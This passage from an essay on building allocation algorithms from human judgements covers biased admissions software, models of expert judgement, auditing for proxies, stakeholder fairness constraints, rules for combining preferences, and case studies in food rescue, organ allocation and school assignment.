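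Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program only copied the selectors' bias and added none of its own. They are probably right about where the penalties came from, but it is less certain that the program did no additional harm. Sixty applicants out of 2,000 is only 3%, so the program could have rejected somewhat more women and minority applicants than the panel did and still correlated closely with the panel's gradings. Collier reports that Franglen's response to being caught was "It used to be worse", which suggests that the penalties had changed over time.

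The program also made the discrimination easier to prove, because only St George's had written its penalties down as numbers. Collier could change an applicant's race and sex and see how the score changed, which would have been impossible at a school where people read the forms. St George's had a higher share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools, at about 12% compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. Those figures do not show which school discriminated more, because nobody knew how many people from each group had applied.

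### Models that do better than the people they copy

Good evidence also supports Franglen's basic idea. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell which of 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic and which were neurotic, using only each patient's results on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 results to each psychologist's ratings, without using the real diagnoses, and then compared both the psychologist's and the model's judgements with those diagnoses.

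| Who made the judgement | Correlation with the real diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Best possible weighted sum | 0.46 |

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the models outperformed 26 of the 29 psychologists they imitated. A psychologist gets bored, tired or distracted and may judge the same results differently on another day, while the model applies the psychologist's usual weights every time. Dawes found the same pattern in several other studies and knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than models of themselves (74% correct against 72%). When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and reanalysed those data, most of the models did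 better than the loan officers.

Reducing noise can also make an allocation fairer. Arbuzov describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two separate committees judged the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If decisions on housing applications depended that much on which caseworker read them, a model of the caseworkers would at least treat similar people alike.

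However, the improvement comes from removing random error, and Goldberg's results show that this does little to correct shared mistakes. Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgements had already removed most of their noise, and a model of the average did no better than the average. Both remained well short of the best possible weighted sum. As a group, the psychologists gave some of the questionnaire's scales the wrong weights, and the model kept those weights. At St George's, the equivalent was the penalty for a foreign name, which the program applied every time, even where a tired selector might sometimes have overlooked the name.

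Dawes also gives a reason to doubt that experts' weights are worth copying. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. A formula that equally weighted test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's previous college reached 0.48. (The committee's figure is based on only 23 students and the formula's on 111.) Dawes thinks people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. If so, an authority could ask its operators for criteria and ignore their implied weights, though a prejudiced operator could still propose a prejudiced criterion.

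All of these comparisons needed an outcome to check against, such as a diagnosis, a bankruptcy or a later rating. Franglen checked his program only against the panel whose decisions it imitated, so a perfect result would have meant that it had copied all of the panel's prejudice. An authority that wants to learn what is fair is usually in the same position. It can find out later whether a patient recovered, but no later event will show whether seven clinics in North was a fair number.

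## Can an inherited bias be found and removed?

An authority that suspects a bias can look for it and limit its effects even without an outcome to check against. It can leave facts out of the questions, test the finished software, add constraints to the learned objective, correct for known errors, or let people overrule the result. Each method works only if someone has already decided what should not count, or what a fair result would look like.

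### Leaving an attribute out

The simplest precaution is to omit any attribute that should have no influence. The kidney survey left out race for this reason, and a respondent who never learns a patient's race cannot directly favour one race. Freedman and colleagues admit that subtler forms of bias may remain.

A bias can persist through a proxy, an attribute that carries information about a missing one. At St George's, surname and place of birth stood in for race. Franglen wrote those rules himself, but an algorithm can pick up a proxy without anyone intending it. Suppose prejudiced caseworkers take 10 points off the score of every housing applicant in group B. An analyst deletes group membership from the records and fits a formula to the scores. The records still contain addresses, and 80% of group B live in the east of the city, compared with 20% of group A.

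If the groups are the same size and otherwise alike, four in five applicants from the east belong to group B, so applicants from the east have lost an average of 8 points and those from the west 2. The best-fitting formula takes 2 points off everyone and another 6 for living in the east. Group B then loses an average of 6.8 points and group A 3.2, so deleting the attribute narrows the gap between them from 10 points to 3.6. However, members of group A who live in the east now lose 8 points because of the caseworkers' prejudice against group B. If 95% of group B and 5% of group A lived in the east, the deletion would narrow the gap only to 8.1 points.

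Screening works better in surveys than in records. Researchers can combine fictional patients' attributes freely, so the weight on heavy drinking reflects what respondents think of drinking, unless drinking makes them think of a particular group. An operator making real decisions sees the whole person, so the weight may also reflect other traits. Even a weight given in good faith can disadvantage one group more than others. If heavy drinking is more common in South, fewer patients there will get kidneys, and people may disagree about whether that is a bias or the fair result of a legitimate criterion.

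A screen also can't be better than the opinions it is based on. The kidney survey included age because most people said it should count. Someone who thinks age should be off limits, like race, would say that the survey let in one bias while screening out another.

### Changing one fact at a time

An authority that deletes race from all its records can no longer check how its software treats people of different races. It is usually better to hide the attribute from the software but keep it for auditors.

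Auditors can then use matched pairs of cases that are identical except for the protected attribute. Joe Collier's test at St George's worked this way. A single applicant was enough because the program always gave the same answer to the same form. People are less consistent, so testing them takes longer. If operators choose a patient from group A over an equal patient from group B 55% of the time, an auditor needs about 400 answers to reduce the margin of error to five percentage points. An operator who sees both versions may also notice the test and even out the answers, so auditors should give the versions to different people.

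A matched pair shows only the direct effect of the attribute. The housing formula does not use group membership, so changing an applicant's group does not change the score. The formula therefore passes the test, even though group B still loses 3.6 points more than group A. To detect the proxy, the auditor would also have to change the address, and then decide which other characteristics to change along with group membership. Comparing the groups' average scores would reveal the gap, but such gaps can also have legitimate causes.

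For whole allocations, an auditor can swap the districts' circumstances. If the real treatment rates were reversed, clinics could treat 20 patients a day in North and 30 in South. Software that had learned a weight of 0.7 on North would still send seven clinics there. Software that had learned equal weights and an α of about 0.32 would send seven to South, because its allocation depends on the treatment rates and not on the district's name.

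Auditors can also read the fitted weights if the formula is short enough. A weight of 0.7 on North is a good reason to question the dispatcher, but it could reflect either a defensible priority or a prejudice.

### Putting a floor under the result

An authority can limit how far a tilt goes without finding its cause. Suppose the software has learned a weight of 0.7 on North, and the authority adds a constraint that guarantees 100 patients a day in each district. South then needs five clinics, so the software sends five clinics to each district. The constraint works whether the dispatcher was prejudiced, mistaken or following an old rule.

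| Guaranteed patients in each district | Clinics in North | Patients in North | Patients in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 210 | 60 |
| 80 | 6 | 180 | 80 |
| 100 | 5 | 150 | 100 |
| 120 | 4 | 120 | 120 |

In every row, South gets only the guaranteed minimum. Whoever sets this floor therefore determines the allocation, and the learned objective's only remaining effect is to send everything else North. This brings back the problem that elicitation was supposed to solve. The authority consulted the dispatcher because it could not say what it owed each district, but someone has to answer that question to set a floor of 100.

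A fixed floor can also stop working when conditions change. If new equipment let each clinic in South treat 40 patients, two and a half clinics would satisfy the guarantee, and the software would go back to sending seven to North. With the old equipment and only eight clinics, no allocation would meet the guarantee, because South would need five clinics and North three and a third.

### Constraints from stakeholders

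Stakeholders can help the designer choose the constraints. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) ask stakeholders about pairs of people who face the same decision. For each pair, a stakeholder can say that a fair system must treat the two alike, must treat one at least as well as the other, or may treat them differently. These judgements become constraints on a classifier that is otherwise trained to minimize errors.

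The constraints apply to probabilities. Suppose a stakeholder says that Ben should be treated at least as well as Ann, but the classifier gives Ann a favourable result with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.5, a shortfall of 0.3. The method has two tolerances because stakeholders can contradict each other and their constraints can conflict with accuracy. The designer ignores a shortfall of up to γ in any pair, so if γ is 0.1, Ben's excess shortfall is 0.2. The second tolerance, η, limits the average excess over all pairs, with each pair weighted by the share of stakeholders who asked for that constraint.

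Training works like a repeated game between two players. In each round, one player raises the penalties on the pairs that are treated most unfairly, and the other finds the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. After many rounds, the final system chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. Jung and colleagues prove that this system's accuracy can come as close as the designer likes to the best possible within the tolerances, provided that each training step finds the best classifier.

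An experiment tested this method with 43 undergraduates and the records of 5,829 defendants from the COMPAS dispute. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, including their age, race and criminal history but not whether they were arrested again, and said whether the two should get the same prediction. Each pair that a student said should be treated the same became a constraint on the classifier. Without constraints, the classifier was wrong 32% of the time. Some students' constraints could be largely satisfied with only slightly more errors. Others conflicted so badly with accuracy that the best compromise was to mix the accurate classifier with random guesses, and satisfying them fully raised the error rate to 50%. Among students who set about 16 constraints each, error rates still differed by nearly eight percentage points at the same tolerance for violations, so the choice of pairs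 mattered as well as the number.

Jung and colleagues then pooled all 1,432 constraints. They could match the unconstrained classifier's accuracy while violating the average constraint by about 25%. They interpret this to mean that a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. The result also means that a classifier could satisfy most of what the students asked for without losing accuracy.

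The students were not affected by COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from the students' answers. A larger limitation is that stakeholders can be prejudiced too. The method accepts any set of constraints, so someone who always demands that group A be treated at least as well as group B will get constraints that require this. Jung and colleagues use people's judgements to correct an objective learned from records, which helps when the records are biased and the people are not.

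### Modelling the mistakes

An analyst who knew that the dispatcher habitually sends two extra clinics to North could subtract them. But the analyst cannot separate the dispatcher's values from errors using behaviour alone, so some further assumption is needed.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person makes the same kinds of mistakes in similar tasks, and either that the person is reasonably competent or that the analyst knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. An authority could create a task with a known goal by asking the dispatcher to share out ten crates of vaccine in proportion to published case numbers. If the two districts have equal numbers and the dispatcher sends seven crates to North, the extra two are an error, and the analyst can look for the same error in the clinic decisions. But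 a dispatcher who divides the vaccine correctly may still be prejudiced when the instructions leave more room for judgement.

Shah and colleagues tested their method on simulated travellers crossing small maps with good and bad squares. Some travellers were short-sighted or overconfident, and some also moved partly at random. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the travellers planned, and used it to infer which squares the travellers were trying to reach. They then calculated the best routes for the inferred goals. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward these routes earned across 12 kinds of traveller.

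| What the analyst assumed | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Travellers plan perfectly | 67% |
| Travellers plan well but slip at random | 80% |
| Travellers are roughly competent, and their errors can be learned | 86% |
| Their errors can be learned from tasks with known goals | 90% |

Learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network could only approximate planning. For travellers who planned perfectly, goals inferred with the network earned about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact mathematical model. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation lost more than the learning gained. Their full results support learning more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact model earned only 9% for some of the travellers who slipped at random, and 72% on average. When Shah and colleagues neither assumed competence nor had known goals,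 the method recovered almost nothing.

Any real model of a person's mistakes will be slightly wrong, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Suppose the dispatcher gives both districts equal weight but habitually adds two clinics to North. If an analyst misjudges the size of this habit, the inferred weight will be off in proportion. An analyst who assumes one extra clinic will infer a weight of 0.6 on North, and one who assumes three will infer 0.4 and tilt the software towards South.

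Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that something similar holds more generally, but only under a condition. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a goal becomes more important to someone, it must not become more likely again as the goal's importance increases further. The expected squared error in the inferred objective is then at most a constant times the average gap between the person's assumed and actual behaviour. Without the condition, a tiny gap can produce a huge error, although their example is contrived because the person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the analyst happened to observe. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and found that players tended to misjudge gravity. As they made their model more like the players, the inferred goal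 became steadily more accurate.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an analyst using the standard models of behaviour can infer a badly wrong objective if they are even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future. Hong and colleagues avoid much of this problem by assuming that only one objective fits the data. The discounting result applies only when decisions affect what happens later, so it matters more when studying a dam operator than when studying a dispatcher who starts afresh each morning.

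### Discounting suspicious answers

A newer approach gives less weight to answers that look biased, without changing the model of the person. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use this approach to train language models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A separate language model estimates the probability that each human choice reflects a known mental shortcut, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. The higher the probability, the less that choice counts in training.

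In a purpose-built dataset, three of every four choices favoured a typically human mistake. Ordinary training on this dataset reduced a model's accuracy from 42.4% to 1.8%. When training discounted the suspicious choices, accuracy reached 67.6%. The improvement depended almost entirely on whether the judging model could recognise the mistake. It was over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judging model identified with more than 85% accuracy, and at most one point for the four that it identified little better than chance.

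These questions had known right answers, and the choices were simulated. Horter and colleagues also left out stereotyping, which they class as a social rather than a cognitive bias. The method might therefore help with a dispatcher who overestimates illness in North because of a memorable outbreak, since the estimate can be checked against the real illness figures. There is no evidence yet that it would help with a dispatcher who thinks less of people in South.

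An analyst could also run experiments on the person. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose clinics in North have a good day 90% of the time and clinics in South 75%, but the dispatcher notices only two-thirds of the good days. The dispatcher then behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a world where the figures are 60% and 50%. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell these two people apart, however long the observer watches. An authority that also keeps records of how the clinics performed is better placed to tell them apart.

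Confirmation bias, the tendency to dismiss evidence against what one already believes, is easier to expose. If the observer makes a favoured option fail enough times in a row, an unbiased person will give it up and a biased one will stick with it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test works, but note that it may reveal nothing about a fixed bias like the one in the example. No authority should make real clinics fail in order to test a dispatcher, so the test would have to be a training exercise, where the dispatcher might behave differently.

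### Letting people overrule the software

If some bias is likely to survive all of this, people need a way to stop the software when it does harm. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes three levels of authority to suspend an algorithm. An engineer on duty could suspend it for four hours because of an immediate danger. A city official could suspend it for 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service crossed agreed thresholds, and a board with community members could do so for 30 days if the harm was serious and persistent. Each time, the system would switch to a simpler, pre-tested policy, and someone would log and review the decision.

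In one of Mushkani's simulations, older people used a community centre until ten at night, but the software turned the heating down at eight. An override removed two hours of discomfort and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours. In another simulation, a power shortage forced the controller to cut supply. Relative to their demand, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 5.61 times as much electricity as everyone else. Overrides reduced this ratio to 0.69 without changing the total cut.

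The suggested threshold for intervening was a ratio of 1.2. Inverted to show the other customers' side, the ratio of 0.69 becomes 1.45, which would have crossed the threshold if it had applied to them. Favouring people with medical needs is easy to defend, but the threshold builds in the decision to favour them, and Mushkani says each community should set its own threshold.

The simulations assume that people use overrides well, but the person who can overrule the software may have the same bias that the authority was trying to remove. Suppose the corrected software sends five clinics to each district, and on half of all days the dispatcher changes this to seven for North and three for the other district. North then gets six on average. If the authority later retrains the software on those records, the weight on North will rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and the overrides will have reintroduced the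 bias. If the authority logs overrides, auditors can check whether they consistently favour one district. Appeals have a different weakness, because they mostly help people who know they can appeal and have time to do it.

Authorities can also repeat the elicitation every few years. Keswani and colleagues observe that researchers usually collect moral preferences only once, although preferences change, and that the right response to a change depends on its cause. Repeating the elicitation can correct a weight that reflects an old outbreak or a nursing shortage that has since ended, but not one that reflects a settled prejudice, because people will give the same answers again.

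### Where the standard comes from

If the dispatcher's decisions are the authority's only evidence of what is fair, the objective that fits them best defines fairness. Seven clinics in North is then fair by definition, and there is no bias to find. Calling the seventh clinic a bias requires a standard from outside those decisions, such as a law against discrimination or a principle that both districts count equally. But whoever supplies that standard is specifying part of the objective. If the authority already knows enough to correct the dispatcher, it may not have needed to consult the dispatcher.

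One answer is that a standard can be incomplete. The authority may be certain that contempt for people in South should not count, but still not know how to weigh 30 patients in one district against 20 in the other. It can forbid some reasons and leave the rest to elicitation.

A more ambitious answer is that the standard can come from the same people, if they judge more carefully. Freedman and colleagues point out that people often have racial and gender biases that they reject and would not want a machine to copy. Someone who favours one group in quick choices may sincerely say, when asked directly, that group membership should not matter. Correcting the quick choices then respects that person's own values. John Rawls described moral reasoning similarly, as adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

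This reply explains why the kidney researchers could ask the public which attributes to exclude and then ask the public to choose between patients. It also suggests showing the dispatcher the fitted weight of 0.7 and asking whether it seems right. If the dispatcher is surprised by the number and disowns it, the authority has a reason to change it that does not depend on anyone else's opinion.

When someone's stated principle and decisions conflict, it is hard to know which to correct. A dispatcher might say that only medical need should count, and then keep favouring North after meeting its frail patients. The decisions may be a lapse from the principle, or the principle may have been too simple. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's choices risks paternalism, but say they do it only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose irrationally. That defence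 works for puzzles about probability, where a proof can show people that they were wrong, but no proof can show how many clinics South should have.

Careful judgements can also be prejudiced. The excuses people might have offered for the penalties at St George's were reasoned arguments, and it took outsiders to reject them. If the dispatcher still supports the 0.7 after thinking it over, and the residents of South object, more reflection by the dispatcher is unlikely to settle the disagreement. The authority then has to decide how much weight to give the dispatcher and the residents.

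## Whose judgements should count, and how are they combined?

When a dispatcher and residents disagree, the authority has to choose whom to consult and how to combine their answers. Either choice can change the allocation, even if everyone's judgements stay the same.

### What each group knows, and what it stands to gain

| Group | What its members know best | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
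| Operators (the dispatcher) | Which constraints matter, and how past allocations worked out | An easier job, and approval of their past decisions |
| Recipients (patients in each district) | What they need, and what going without costs them | More clinics in their own district |
| Providers (clinic staff) | What it takes to deliver care in each place | Shorter journeys and better hours |
| The public (taxpayers) | What they would pay for and put up with | Very little directly |

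The groups that know most also tend to have most at stake. Taxpayers have little reason to favour either district, but also little reason to think hard about the question.

Evidence from shift work suggests that it is risky for an authority to let operators answer for everyone, even though they deal with all the other groups. Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, asked 25 shift workers, mostly in fast food and retail, which of two colleagues should get a shift. Each worker answered about 34 such questions. Workers gave the most weight to reliability, followed by performance, then need (such as having had fewer hours than requested), and the least to seniority.

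The researchers also interviewed three managers who draw up schedules. All three leaned towards meeting everyone's preferences to the same extent, even if this lowered total satisfaction. This is surprising, since one might expect managers in particular to reward performance.

However, the two groups' answers are not directly comparable, because the workers decided who should get a single shift, while the managers talked about whole schedules and never answered the paired comparisons. Managers may also act differently from what they consider fair. While preparing the study, Lee and colleagues found from a published report and interviews with two other managers that most managers gave more hours to people who were reliable and good at sales.

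The workers also disagreed with each other. Full-time workers gave seniority an average weight of 0.30 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and part-time workers gave it 0.10, perhaps because full-time workers expected to benefit from it. The workers agreed even less about their own schedules, where almost every feature was the top priority for at least one of them. One worker complained of repeatedly getting shifts on days when the manager knew they were unavailable. A manager describing what "the workers" want would miss much of this.

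### Combining three answers

Suppose the authority asks three people how much weight to put on North. A patient in North wants 0.9, a taxpayer wants 0.5, and a patient in South wants 0.4. Under the logarithmic objective, these weights would give North nine, five and four clinics respectively. The table shows the result of combining their answers under three rules, first if everyone is honest and then if the patient in South reports a weight of 0.

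| Rule | Clinics in North, honest answers | Clinics in North, South's patient reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 4.7 |
| Median (the middle answer) | 5 | 5 |
| One person's answer, drawn at random | 9, 5 or 4 | 9, 5 or 0 |

Under the mean, people can benefit by exaggerating. The patient in South wants four clinics in North, and the false answer brings the result down from six to 4.7. The patient in North can respond by reporting 1, which makes the mean 0.5. Nobody can then do better by changing their answer, because the two patients are already at the ends of the scale and the taxpayer has the desired result. The authority ends up with a reasonable allocation, but it has recorded extreme views that neither patient holds.

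Under the median, the patient in South gains nothing by lying. Any answer below 0.5 leaves the result at 0.5, and any answer above 0.5 moves it the wrong way. The same is true whenever people are choosing a single number and each prefers results closer to their own favourite. But the median ignores how far away the other answers are. If 51 people want 0.9 and 49 want 0.4, North gets nine clinics under the median and about 6.6 under the mean.

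A random draw also makes answering honestly the best strategy, because an answer matters only if it is drawn, and it then takes effect exactly as given. A patient in South who reported 0 might leave North with no clinics, which that patient does not want. If the authority drew a new name every week, each person's answer would apply a third of the time and North would average six clinics. A random draw may be tolerable for a weekly rota, but it is much harder to defend for a rule that will last ten years.

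People can also rank the options instead of stating a number. The Borda rule gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. If the options are nine, five and four clinics in North, honest rankings give them two, four and three points respectively, so the option of five clinics wins. But if the patient in South pretends to prefer nine clinics to five, all three options tie on three points.

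The authority also has to decide whether to give equal weight to people or to groups. Suppose eight clinic staff want a weight of 0.7 on North and two patients want 0.3. The mean is 0.62 if every person counts equally and 0.5 if the two groups do. Weighting people equally gives more influence to whichever group answers surveys most readily, while weighting groups equally makes each patient's answer in this example count four times as much as a staff member's.

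### What an average hides

Averaging is less favourable to minorities than it looks when the objective has several criteria, even though every answer moves the result a little. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined a proposal for self-driving cars based on the Moral Machine, an online exercise in which millions of people judged whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers had proposed estimating each participant's weights and averaging them.

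Averaging people's weights can give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. Suppose 70% of people think only urgency should decide who gets a kidney, and 30% think only waiting time should. Averaging gives urgency a weight of 0.7 and waiting time a weight of 0.3. The two groups disagree whenever one patient is more urgent and the other has waited longer. The minority then gets its way only if the difference in waiting time is more than 2.3 times the difference in urgency (0.7/0.3), with both measured on a common scale. If every combination of differences is equally likely, that happens in 26% of the disputed cases, rather than 30%.

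The gap widens as the groups' views diverge. Feffer and colleagues represent each group's weights as an arrow whose direction shows the group's priorities. In the kidney example, the arrows are at right angles. If they were 150 degrees apart, so that the groups wanted nearly opposite things, the same minority would win only about 13% of disputes.

The majority can remove what influence the minority has by answering strategically. Suppose the majority claims to want a weight of 0.90 on urgency and −0.43 on waiting time, as though a long wait should count against a patient. The negative weight exactly cancels the minority's honest answers, and the software ranks patients by urgency alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority always has an answer like this. They also show that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups' answers are stable, meaning that neither group would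 gain by changing its own. If the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, no stable set of answers exists.

The table compares three rules for a minority of 30% whose priorities are at right angles to the majority's.

| Rule | Disputes the minority wins, honest answers | Disputes it wins, strategic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average each weight | 26% | 0% |
| Take the median of each weight | 0% | 0% |
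| Draw one person's weights for each case | 30% | 30% |

In this deliberately simple model, each group is unanimous, knows its own size, and can report any weights it likes. Members of the public who compare fictional patients lack the information needed to cheat and have little reason to do so. Transplant centres have more information and a stronger incentive. A designer could also reject implausible answers, such as negative weights. Neither group in the kidney example could then gain by answering dishonestly, and the minority would keep its 26%.

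It is also debatable whether a minority should win in proportion to its size. Drawing weights at random protects people with an unusual but defensible view of fairness, but it equally protects people who are prejudiced against South. Averaging gives the minority some influence, whereas a separate majority vote on each case would give it none. But that influence is smaller than weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make it look.

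### Models that vote on food deliveries

Another approach combines people's decisions instead of their weights. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and on a busy day each handled more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

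*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent building an algorithm with the people involved. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, recent donations and five other factors. A program learned a weighted sum of these factors from each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule.

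For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. Each model's vote is weighted by the participant's role, because all but one of the participants asked thought that influence should depend on it. The researchers averaged the shares of the vote that these participants proposed for each group, then divided each group's share equally among its members.

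| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

One staff member's model therefore counts about as much as those of five recipient organisations. The other groups largely agreed to this. Thirteen of the 15 people who proposed shares gave the staff the largest share, because the staff run the operation and see all of it. Donors mostly put themselves last because they are not involved after the food leaves.

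The clients who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Leaving them out is a serious gap, because only clients know some things, such as whether the food arrives when they can collect it. The participants had volunteered after an email from the charity, and all but one were white.

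The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers' decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

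The algorithm did better on every measure, including distance, which the charity had feared would increase. Some of the improvement probably came from considering every eligible organisation each time, which a busy dispatcher working from memory cannot do. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32. But random choice does not favour poorer areas, so the shift towards them seems to reflect what participants asked for. The test was a simulation, so it did not check whether volunteers would accept the trips or pantries would accept the food. It also did not include a version with different voting shares, so it cannot show how much the 46% share mattered.

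The final vote would have hidden differences between the groups' models. Staff gave much more weight to travel time and to the time since an organisation last received food, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly across most factors. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member suggested an explanation: "I think you end up hearing from the people who care."

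The software therefore shows dispatchers each group's ranking of an organisation and the combined score, and the dispatchers make the final choice. This keeps disagreement visible, but it also returns power to the group that already had the most votes. One volunteer was dismayed that the staff gave so little weight to poverty and access to food. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less than before.

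### Weighing criteria for organs

The US transplant network consulted far more people than the Pittsburgh project, but gave them less control. Their answers were advisory, whereas each Pittsburgh participant had a model that voted on their behalf. The network calls its points system continuous distribution because a gradually changing score replaces fixed boundaries, such as the old 250-mile line for lungs. After 196 people answered the lung exercise, the network simulated candidate formulas and a committee settled the weights.

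The balance between urgency and survival after transplant shows how the advice compares with the result.

| Source | Urgency | Survival after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before the exercise | 67 | 33 |
| Hospital professionals | 56 | 44 |
| General public | 36 | 64 |
| Score introduced in 2023 | 50 | 50 |

The score moved away from the old policy in the direction both groups wanted, and ended up between their answers. It was closer to the answer of the professionals, who were also the largest group of participants. An even split is easy to explain, which may have helped, but it matches neither group's answer.

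Participants disagreed very little about placement efficiency, and the original score gave it roughly the weight they wanted. The network's board still raised that weight less than three years later because out-of-order allocations had risen. Participants had said how much efficiency should matter, but the network could not have learned from any questionnaire about values how hospitals and the organisations that place organs would respond to the new score.

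The old weight may not have caused that rise, but the change shows that a consultation does little to protect the weights it produces from being changed later. The answers from the network's 2022 kidney exercise were also advisory.

### Adding up how much people mind inequality

Participants in the lung exercise could influence the weights, but the objective was still a sum of points for individual patients. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), let participants change the objective itself by reporting how much they mind inequality. Each participant's value for an allocation is

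v = u − a × (how far others are ahead) − b × (how far others are behind)

Here u is the participant's own benefit. The number a measures how much the participant dislikes having less than others, and b measures how much they dislike having more. Each bracket is an average over all the other participants, where anyone who is not ahead counts as zero in the a term and anyone who is not behind counts as zero in the b term. The planner chooses the allocation with the largest sum of these values. If everyone reports zero for a and b, this sum is the ordinary total of the participants' benefits.

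Suppose each district is one participant and its benefit is the number of patients treated. Sending all ten clinics to North treats 300 patients there and none in South. Moving one clinic to South lowers the total by 10 patients and narrows the gap between the districts by 50. Whether the move is worth it depends on the sum of North's dislike of being ahead and South's dislike of being behind. No move is worth it if that sum is below 0.2, but if it is above 0.2, every move is worth it until the districts are equal, at 120 patients each.

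The result therefore jumps from no clinics in South at 0.19 to six at 0.21. At 0.21, this change raises the sum of the participants' values only from 237 to 240, while 60 fewer patients are treated. At 0.4, it raises the sum from 180 to 240 for the same reduction in patients treated. An authority using this method would want to know how close its participants were to the threshold, because small errors in their answers could determine the allocation.

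Shirali and colleagues prove a limit on how much the ordinary total can fall. For two participants, if s is the sum of those two numbers, the loss is at most 2s/(1 + s) of the largest possible total. When s is 0.21, the limit is 35%, compared with an actual loss of 20% in the clinic example. When s is small, the limit is close to 2s, so it grows roughly in proportion to how much people mind inequality.

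The limit does not grow with the number of participants. If everybody's a and b are 0.05, the total can fall by at most about 18%. Fixed requirements, such as a guaranteed fair share for everyone, can reduce the total much more, since their price of fairness can approach 100%. Participants who only mildly dislike inequality would not accept such a large loss to remove it, so maximizing the sum of their values never requires one.

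One person's loss has no such limit. Shirali and colleagues show that a participant's benefit can shrink by a factor close to the number of participants, even when people mind inequality only slightly. This happens when everyone wants much the same things and maximising the ordinary total would give nearly everything to the one person who values them slightly more. If a hundred people share equally instead, that person keeps about a hundredth. Shirali and colleagues blame the unequal starting allocation for the size of this loss, and most people would agree.

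A bigger worry is that participants may exaggerate. If the true values of the two numbers add up to 0.15, South can go from no patients to 120 by overstating how much it minds being behind. Shirali and colleagues' main results assume honest reports, but an appendix describes payments that make honesty the best strategy by charging each participant for the loss their report causes others. That might work for dividing goods among firms, but few health authorities could charge patients for their opinions about fairness. The work is also entirely theoretical, so it doesn't test whether people can put a number on their dislike of inequality.

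### When none of the options is acceptable

All these designs let people influence how a fixed supply is shared, but not object to the supply itself. Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this criticism in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using San Francisco's public schools as their example. From 2011, families ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as efficiently as possible. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. In 2018, with families frustrated and schools still segregated, it voted to redesign the system.

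Better optimisation would not have helped much because, according to Robertson and Salehi, the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income even if every child had got their first choice. Families' choices already reflected unequal circumstances. A parent without a car could not realistically choose a distant school with no bus route, and many parents relied on friends' opinions about which schools were good. Ranking the existing schools also gave parents no way to ask for strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources. A group representing African American parents wanted these programmes so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good education.

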